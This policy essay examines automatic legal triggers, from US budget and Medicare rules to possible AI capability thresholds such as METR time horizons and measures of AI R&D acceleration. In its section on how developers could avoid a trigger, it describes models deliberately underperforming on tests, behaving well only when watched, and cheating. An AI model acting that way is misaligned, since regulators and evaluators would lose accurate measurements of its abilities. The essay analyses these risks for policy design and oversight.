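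The choice of tasks could therefore affect how soon the law is triggered. A 16-hour horizon would reach 40 hours after about 1.3 doublings, while a three-hour horizon would take 3.7. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening because performance on real research tasks has grown much more slowly than the METR chart would predict.

In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful.

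Better tests help researchers, but a law that refers to METR's time horizon would have to specify which version of the test it means. Otherwise METR, a private organisation with about 30 staff, could alter the date the law takes effect by changing the test's tasks. But a fixed version would soon be too easy for the strongest models.

METR has also proposed a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent is cheaper. The measure includes the cost of computing, which the time horizon leaves out. In a contest to train a small language model faster, six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. But METR had to estimate the human cost, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mainly from interviews with two people and an AI model's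 estimates.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of added software

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve completely. At its release, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI-designed memory-management features, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

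A law with a threshold of 80% would have been triggered under one setup but not the other on the same day. The foundation treats the standard result as the fair comparison between models, which is sensible for a ranking. Lawmakers writing a safety law would have more reason to use the higher score, because customers and criminals will use whatever software works best. But a developer could then withhold its best software from the test.

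The speed of the change is another difficulty. The top score rose from almost zero to over 60% in about six months. A law with a 50% threshold and a six-month preparation period would have had to start preparations around the time the benchmark came out.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

Developers' internal figures relate more directly to the danger that Clymer and colleagues describe. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If a law had set the threshold at 25%, a small change in how those models applied the word "led" could have determined whether the threshold was met.

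A survey at OpenAI comes close to measuring the first of the two thresholds in the table above. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. Clymer and colleagues' definition requires the agents to be worth more than half of the engineers and researchers, so by this measure OpenAI was close to the threshold but below it. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical choice, and researchers who knew that an answer above 50% would bring new legal duties might guess lower.

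Staff estimates can also differ greatly from measured progress. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were growing only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Writing code 12 times faster does not make progress 12 times faster if researchers still have to wait for experiments.

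That estimate of 1.9 comes from the kind of outside investigation a trigger might require. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring all of its internal AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August, it reported that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

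METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Anthropic may still have been right in August, because METR's estimate was for October.

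A statute with a threshold of 2 would have to provide for this kind of uncertainty, and where it placed the burden of proof would matter more here than the threshold itself. The best estimate for benchmark scores is 1.9, and METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The law would be triggered if developers had to show that the true figure was below 2. It would not be triggered if it relied on the best estimate or required the regulator to prove that the figure was above 2.

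### How far ahead a trigger has to fire

These indicators can grow exponentially, so they keep rising while a government prepares its response, as infections did in Germany. If an indicator doubles every D months and the response takes L months to begin, the indicator grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in the meantime. For the response to be in place when the indicator reaches a given level, legislators have to set the threshold at that level divided by 2^(L/D).

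METR's original 2025 chart showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months. More recent models have improved faster, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 (2^1.5) during a six-month response lag and by a factor of eight (2^3) during a 12-month lag. The table shows the threshold a legislature would need to set to have safeguards in place when models reach a time horizon of 40 hours.

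| Doubling time | Threshold with a 6-month lag | Threshold with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 4 months | 14.1 hours | 5 hours |
| 7 months | 22.1 hours | 12.2 hours |

With a four-month doubling time, models have already passed both thresholds, because METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Such a law would therefore trigger immediately if passed now. For safeguards that take two years to prepare, the horizon would double six times, a factor of 64, so the threshold is about 38 minutes, which OpenAI's o1 passed in December 2024.

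The right threshold depends on the doubling time, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose a legislature chooses five hours because it expects the horizon to double every four months and the safeguards to begin 12 months after the threshold is met, when the horizon would be 40 hours. If the horizon actually doubles every three months, it will be 80 hours when the safeguards begin, twice the intended level. If it doubles every seven months, it will be about 16 hours, and the safeguards will begin nine months earlier than necessary.

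AI that speeds up AI research could also shorten the doubling time during the lag. If it fell from four months to two halfway through a 12-month lag, the horizon would grow almost 23-fold instead of eightfold.

Measurement causes part of the lag. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that results may appear some time after a model's release, and that METR skips some models because of limited capacity. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 55% during an 11-week investigation like the one at Anthropic.

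### How developers could avoid a trigger

AI developers now want high scores on capability tests. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's time horizons. If a high score brought costly duties, developers would have a reason to show the regulator a lower one.

The simplest way for a company to avoid triggering such a law would be to choose which models to test. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR found that these were behind much of the acceleration in AI progress. Outsiders who look only at public models can reasonably conclude that the pace has hardly changed. A law that required testing at release would miss a model that a company used only for its own research, which is the use that matters most for research automation.

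A company could also make a model look weak, for example by giving it little time or poor software during tests. Or it could delay its tests so that the regulator learned of a strong model months after staff had begun using it.

Models may behave differently under test even if nobody at the company intends it. A model that recognises a test could deliberately perform below its ability, or behave well only while it expects someone to be watching. METR thought the obvious cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that people would notice more serious misbehaviour too. If later models cheated much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide their cheating.

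Finally, a developer could avoid a law that covers models trained in a country by training them elsewhere. A law that covers models sold in the country would not reach a foreign company that keeps its best model for internal research. An international agreement could cover both cases, but each government would need a way to check what companies in other countries were doing. The American and Chinese contributors to the paper by Clymer and colleagues agreed on where the thresholds should be, but only as goals for developers.

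### Checks and their costs

Independent evaluators could remedy selective testing, but their access now depends on the companies. METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR (2026) says that it did not design this work to verify compliance with any threshold. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

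Even the 11-week investigation at Anthropic produced a report that outsiders cannot fully check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, out of concern that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since publishing the evidence could speed up the progress that worries safety researchers.

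A statute could give evaluators a right of access and let them send the full evidence to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would need secure systems, staff able to judge that evidence, and money to pay for the evaluations. The evaluator METR relies mainly on private philanthropy and receives free computing credits from the major AI companies, which could withdraw them. A government could instead charge all large developers a fee, so that no company paid its own evaluator directly.

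Evaluators would also need a version of each model without its usual safety restrictions. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the model's raw reasoning. Without this access, a tester might mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. Sharing an unrestricted version creates a risk of theft or misuse.

Using several indicators makes it harder to avoid a trigger by manipulating one of them. Suppose three indicators make independent errors, and each gives a false alarm 10% of the time and detects a real problem 80% of the time. The table shows how the rule for combining them affects the error rates.

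| Rule | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 27% | Less than 1% |
| At least two of three | 3% | 10% |

Requiring two out of three indicators looks best here, but AI indicators are not independent, so three could be little better than one. A model that hides its abilities could do badly on every test at once, and a company could withhold the same model from all of them.

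To deal with missing results, a law could start the response by default if a developer filed no valid measurement by a deadline. This would remove the benefit of refusing or delaying a test. If the law treated a test with widespread cheating as invalid, the default would also cover results like those of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a careful company could face new duties simply because no evaluator was available. A legislature could soften this by starting with a light duty, such as monthly reports, and adding stricter ones only if the measurement was still missing after several months.

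### Which responses can be written in advance

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments have been bad at predicting how technology will develop and that detailed rules written early often fail. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which dealt with home taping and became mostly obsolete as people began using personal computers. An AI law could fail in the same way if it prescribed a safety method that no longer worked by the time a model reached the law's threshold.

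The definitions can go out of date too. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock propose letting a regulator update such definitions, because Congress is slow to amend statutes. That helps only if the regulator acts, and the European Commission has still not used its power to update its compute threshold.

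Winter and Bullock support conditional rules but put more weight on preparation that would be useful in many futures. Governments could require developers to report test results and incidents, protect employees who report dangers, and hire more AI experts than current rules require. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up their research.

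These measures do not require predicting which danger will appear, so they largely answer the objection that nobody can write the right response in advance. Some of them should still start before a trigger is met. Winter and Bullock estimate that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years. If a government started hiring only after a model reached a time horizon of 40 hours, and the work took two years, the horizon could be 64 times longer by the time the staff were ready. Basic reporting has to come first, because without it the regulator would not know that a threshold had been reached.

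A trigger is better suited to measures that a prepared agency can start quickly but that would be wasteful to run all the time. For example, developers could switch from yearly to monthly reports, and inspectors could move into a company's offices. The government could also call in a reserve of outside experts, as Winter and Bullock suggest. The trigger could also require the regulator to send the legislature a draft bill within 30 days. Congress might ignore the draft, as it ignored the Medicare funding warnings, but it would have a text to start from.

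Stronger powers carry a greater risk of abuse. Critics worry that a government with more capacity to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials can supervise the agencies, but they chose not to recommend broader emergency powers. They point to the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government punished the company over a contract by misusing powers intended for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries.

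This leaves a gap if a model becomes dangerous faster than a legislature can vote. Lawmakers could authorise a narrow restriction in advance and make it expire after 90 days unless they renewed it. For instance, a company whose model crossed a threshold might have to stop giving its agents unsupervised access to the systems it uses to train new models. A false alarm would slow the company's research for three months. If the restriction covered only that company and the horizons of its rivals' models kept doubling every four months, those horizons would grow by about 68% over the same period.

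## What the cases share and where they differ

Congress has repealed both of the Medicare triggers that could cut payments to doctors, but it has kept its triggers for unemployment benefits and failing banks for decades. The table compares these cases with the others and includes a rule that Congress adopted in 1981 to raise income tax brackets as prices rise. That rule has no threshold, but it is a useful comparison because it has lasted.

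| Case | Indicator | Who produces it | Response | Who bears the cost | Has it fired? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Benefits | Unemployment rates | State agencies and a federal survey | Extra weeks of benefit | Federal and state governments | Yes, but it often stopped early | In force since 1970, tightened in the early 1980s |
| Tax brackets | Consumer prices | Federal statisticians | Higher brackets | The Treasury | Adjusts every year | In force |
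| Deficit targets of 1985 | Forecast deficit | The President's budget office, from 1987 | Spending cuts | Users of unprotected programmes | Yes | Congress replaced them in 1990 |
| Budget Control Act | Savings passed by Congress | Congress | Spending cuts | Defence and other programmes | Yes, in 2013 | Congress raised the caps four times; the Medicare cuts continue |
| Pay-As-You-Go | Cost of new laws | The President's budget office, under Congress's rules | Cuts to direct spending | Users of unprotected programmes | No cuts ordered | In force, but Congress clears the balances |
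| Medicare fee formula | Spending on doctors | Medicare officials | Lower fees | Doctors | Yes, from 2002 | 17 overrides, then repeal in 2015 |
| Medicare funding warning | Share paid from general revenue | Medicare's trustees | A proposal from the President | Nobody directly | Yes, 11 times by 2022 | One proposal, no new law |
| Medicare payment board | Forecast spending per patient | Medicare's actuary | Lower payments | Doctors, insurers and drug plans | No | Congress repealed it in 2018 |
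| Bank capital rules | Capital ratios | The bank, checked by examiners | Restrictions, then closure | The bank's owners and managers | Yes, often too late | In force since 1992 |
| German emergency brake | Reported infections | Germany's public health agency | Curfew and closures | Residents | Yes, at once in many districts | Expired in June 2021 |
| EU and California AI laws | Training compute | The developer | Testing and reporting | Large developers | Yes | In force; the EU is reviewing its threshold |
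| AI developers' own policies | Capability tests | The developer | Safeguards or a pause | The developer | Yes | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause; OpenAI paused some work |

Nine of the twelve are American federal laws, so the table can rule out a simple explanation more easily than it can prove one.

### Whether the response pays people or takes from them

Rules that pay people have mostly lasted. Extended Benefits and the tax bracket rule are still in force, while Congress abandoned the deficit targets, the fee formula and the payment board, all of which took money away.

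Research on indexing, the automatic adjustment of benefits or taxes for inflation, suggests a reason. In *Automatic Government* (1988), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver found that indexed programmes made up more than a third of the federal budget. Without indexing, legislators could have voted for popular increases in Social Security pensions and taken the credit. Weaver argues that they often gave this up because they cared more about avoiding blame for unpopular decisions.

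The wish to avoid blame could also explain why automatic cuts fail. Legislators get blamed for repealing an automatic pension increase, but also for failing to stop an automatic fee cut.

The bank rule contradicts this explanation, because it can cost owners their whole investment and has lasted more than thirty years. The 2% cut in Medicare payments has also survived, because Congress keeps extending it to offset the cost of other laws. Extended Benefits has lasted partly by paying out little. Congress tightened the formula, and most states that had adopted the more generous trigger in 2009 dropped it when they had to resume paying half the cost. Someone has to fund every benefit, so a rule that pays people is weaker if those who fund it can opt out.

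### Whether the losers are organized

Doctors are well organized, and Congress overrode the cuts to their fees 17 times. In 2013, Congress helped the aviation agency within a week of flights being delayed, but left the cuts to preschool for poor children in place.

Banks are well organized too, yet they have not got rid of the capital thresholds. The bank rule takes effect against one weak bank at a time, and other banks have little reason to defend that bank because they pay into the insurance fund that would cover its losses. A fee cut, by contrast, affects every doctor on the same day. The AI laws also cover all the largest developers at once, but most of the duties are cheap for companies of that size, which may be why the thresholds in those laws have survived.

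In *Dynamic Legislation* (2019), the law professor Kysar argues that automatic adjustments give interest groups less to bargain over than expiring laws do. When a tax break is about to expire, a legislator can threaten to do nothing unless the companies that benefit offer support. She cites a count of 44 expiring tax provisions before the campaign finance law of 2002 and more than 200 afterwards. She argues that limits on contributions made it worthwhile to ask for them repeatedly. But the increase may have had another cause she describes, which is that budget rules made temporary tax cuts look cheaper than permanent ones.

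Almost every year, doctors had to ask Congress to override the automatic formula for their fees, although by this reasoning the formula should have reduced lobbying. Kysar describes automatic adjustment as very successful and gives the fee formula as an example, mentioning only in a footnote that Congress usually overrode it. Her claim is more convincing for rules that preserve an existing bargain, such as the indexing of tax brackets, than for rules that take money from a large group.

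### Whether the party being judged controls the indicator

Some rules remain in force even though the parties they regulate produce the figures. Banks calculate their own capital, and AI developers calculate their own training compute. Congress, however, repealed two Medicare rules whose figures came from government officials.

Who controls the indicator seems to affect what a rule achieves more than how long it lasts. Someone who can keep the figure on the safe side of a threshold has less reason to seek repeal. The clearest example is the Pay-As-You-Go law, under which Congress decides which costs count and so can prevent every cut without repealing the law.

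The deficit targets were an exception, because by 1990 the deficit was too far above the target for an optimistic forecast to hide the gap. Anthropic's pledge to pause was an exception for a different reason, which is that the company controlled the rule as well as the tests and so could drop the pledge without anyone else's agreement.

In *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, Weaver (1989) argues that governments adopt triggers partly to reduce conflict, bind their successors and avoid blame, and that these aims also influence which trigger they choose. He warns that using a statistic as a trigger often politicizes the statistic and makes policy harmfully rigid.

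Legislators can change the result without altering any data, by changing which measure the law uses. Kysar notes that Congress did this in 2017, when it tied the tax brackets to a different measure of inflation. The new measure usually rises more slowly, so the brackets do too, and people pay slightly more tax each year than they would have under the old one. Germany's law was rigid, because its threshold stayed the same as more people were vaccinated.

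### Whether an override needs a new vote

A trigger is easiest to defeat when the people who should respond can ignore it. Presidents made the Medicare funding warning ineffective by not sending Congress proposals in response, so Congress never had to repeal it.

If only a new law can stop an automatic response, the response goes ahead when legislators cannot agree. The budget cuts of 2013 took effect because Congress could not agree on a replacement. But the need for a vote did not protect the doctors' fee formula or the payment board. Congress had required a three-fifths majority for one way of ending the board, then abolished it through an ordinary budget law.

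The law professor Kamin (2017) offers an explanation for both results in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*. Congress can switch off a trigger by the same process it used to create it, so a trigger cannot restrain lawmakers who agree to switch it off. A trigger matters when one chamber, one party or the President blocks a change that the others want. Congress agreed about doctors' fees because every member had doctors and elderly patients as constituents, but in 2013 it did not agree on what should replace the automatic spending cuts.

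This explanation fits the American cases better than the other three explanations do, but the need for a new vote protects a rule mainly when the automatic response doesn't hurt a large, organized group all at once.

### How a cancelled trigger can still change the outcome

Suppose the House wants to spend $90 billion on a programme and the Senate wants to spend $110 billion. Each prefers amounts closer to its own figure. If existing law provides $100 billion, spending stays there, because any change would be worse for one of them.

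If a trigger cuts spending to $94 billion, the Senate wants the money back but the House refuses, so the cut lasts. If the trigger instead cuts spending to $80 billion, both chambers want to override it. The House will accept up to $100 billion, which is no further from its goal than $80 billion. They will probably settle between $90 billion and $100 billion. The trigger fails in that its $80 billion limit does not last, but spending may still be lower than it would have been without the trigger.

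Kamin reaches the same conclusion in general terms. A trigger can move policy within the range where lawmakers disagree, but cannot hold it outside that range for long. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Gersen makes a similar point about laws that expire. These laws differ from permanent ones only in what happens if nobody acts, but that difference matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much effort.

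Triggers probably influenced the budget deal of 1990 and some of the savings that Congress used to pay for higher doctors' fees. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody can observe the deals that Congress would have made without the triggers. Triggers have more effect than a count of overrides suggests, but they did not cause every saving in the deals that replaced them.

Scholars disagree about whether Congress should use penalties in this way. Kysar thinks they are bound to fail because it is almost impossible to choose the right size of cut. Legislators evade or repeal cuts that are too harsh, as they did with the deficit targets, and live with cuts that are too mild, as they did after 2013. The right size is hard to choose, but the threat of very harsh cuts did produce a deal in 1990.

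Kamin (2017), in *Legislating crisis*, is more sympathetic. He argues that a threatened penalty can give negotiators a deadline, help them enforce a deal, and spare them from settling every detail in advance. He acknowledges that the repeated budget crises of the 2010s measurably damaged the economy and federal agencies. He still tentatively concludes that some of these devices are probably worthwhile, including a modified version of the automatic cuts.

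In his other article, Kamin worries about penalties that nobody cancels. He thinks lawmakers would almost certainly not have agreed in 2011 to the 2013 cuts if they had known the cuts would take effect.

Laws without a trigger carry risks too. In 1983 Congress changed Social Security's taxes and benefits in a deal meant to keep the pension system solvent for at least 75 years. The forecasts proved too optimistic, and by 2016 the system's trustees expected its trust fund to run out in 2034. Kamin notes that Congress had not responded to the worse forecasts, and proposes a rule that would adjust both taxes and benefits as the projected balance changed. Such a rule would spread the tax increases and benefit cuts over several generations, whereas waiting leaves most of them to whoever is working or retired when the fund runs out.

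He thinks automatic rules work best when the new information is a single measurable quantity and lawmakers know what they would do about it. A climate law could issue more emission permits whenever their price rose above a set level. But no formula could take account of new research on how strongly carbon emissions warm the planet, so someone would have to read the research and decide what to do.

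### The democratic objection and the reply

If taxes rise or a curfew begins without a vote, voters may not know whom to hold responsible. The current legislators did not make the decision, and those who did may have retired. According to Kysar, Kamin argued in an earlier paper that automatic laws, on balance, shield current lawmakers from accountability.

A related objection is that past majorities should not govern present ones. Paul Kahn, a law professor, argued in the 1980s that only a constitutional amendment could give one Congress the kind of control over the future that the deficit targets were meant to have. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule replied that a simple majority could raise or repeal the targets, and that Congress had done so several times. Kysar sides with them on the law but says both sides missed a practical problem, which is that a later Congress that doesn't share the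 old goal still has to spend time preventing a penalty. Kamin is less concerned, because every choice, including letting a law go out of date, leaves something for later lawmakers to deal with.

The main reply to the objection about responsibility is that elected legislators did deliberate, only earlier. Kysar adds that a law's effects can change without a vote if nobody updates it. In her example, the tax rate is 10% on the first $10,000 of income and 25% on the rest, so a worker who earns $20,000 pays $3,500, or 17.5%. If all prices and wages then double, the same worker earns $40,000, which buys no more than before. With unchanged brackets she pays $8,500, or about 21%, though no legislator has voted to raise her taxes. Before 1981 Congress periodically offset such increases with tax cuts, which also let its members reward favoured groups.

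This reply works well for tax brackets, because indexing keeps the burden that legislators originally chose. It is weaker for a response that nobody has experienced, such as a national curfew or a sudden tax on AI. It also weakens over time. The members of Congress who debated Extended Benefits in 1970 could not consider today's labour market.

The reply is weakest for penalties. If legislators vote for a cut because they expect a later deal to cancel it, they have considered how to threaten each other but not whether the cut would be good for the country. Voters can reasonably hold them responsible for the threat, but if the cut takes effect, nobody will have seriously argued for it.

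### An automatic start and a later vote

A legislature could let a response start automatically but require a vote to continue it, as with the 90-day restriction on AI research suggested in the previous section. The government could act quickly, and the legislators in office would soon have to take responsibility for what it was doing. They would also have 90 days of evidence that was not available to whoever wrote the law.

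Expiry dates have a mixed record, however. Kysar (2011) doubts that they usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In her later article, she reports that 35 American states once adopted laws under which public agencies would close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. Most observers judged this a failure because the reviews were expensive and did not reduce interest groups' influence over the agencies. Congress has repeatedly renewed a package of temporary tax breaks since the 1970s. In one survey, almost 56% of committee chairs complained that renewing expiring laws took time from other work.

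A required vote also gives power to anyone who can delay it. Emergency unemployment benefits lapsed repeatedly in 2010 because Congress missed its own deadlines. And *In Good Times and Bad* (Kamin, 2014) points out that an expiry date may not coincide with any change in conditions.

A legislature can reduce this risk by deciding in advance whether a response ends or continues if no vote is held, based on who would suffer from a missed deadline. If the response restricts people's freedom or closes a business, it should end unless legislators renew it. The German law worked this way, and its expiry date helped it survive in court. If the response supports people who have lost their income, it should continue until the indicator recovers, because they will still need the money if the legislature is deadlocked.

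For payments, the law could still schedule a vote on whether to stop them early, which would put every member's position on record. Congress has used special rules to protect some bills from delay and amendment, but either chamber can suspend its own rules by a simple majority, as the House did with the Medicare funding warning. A scheduled vote is therefore a weaker guarantee than an expiry date, which takes effect even if a chamber's leaders refuse to hold a vote.

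Legislators can also put the expiry date on the trigger instead of the response, which Kysar suggests as a way to experiment with automatic laws. A benefit trigger might expire after six years, while anyone already receiving payments would keep them until unemployment fell. Lawmakers would have to reconsider the indicator and the threshold regularly, and no one would lose support in the middle of a recession. If they failed to renew the trigger, though, the next recession could begin with no automatic response in place. Setting the renewal deadline a year before the expiry date would make that less likely, because lawmakers who missed the deadline would still have time to act.
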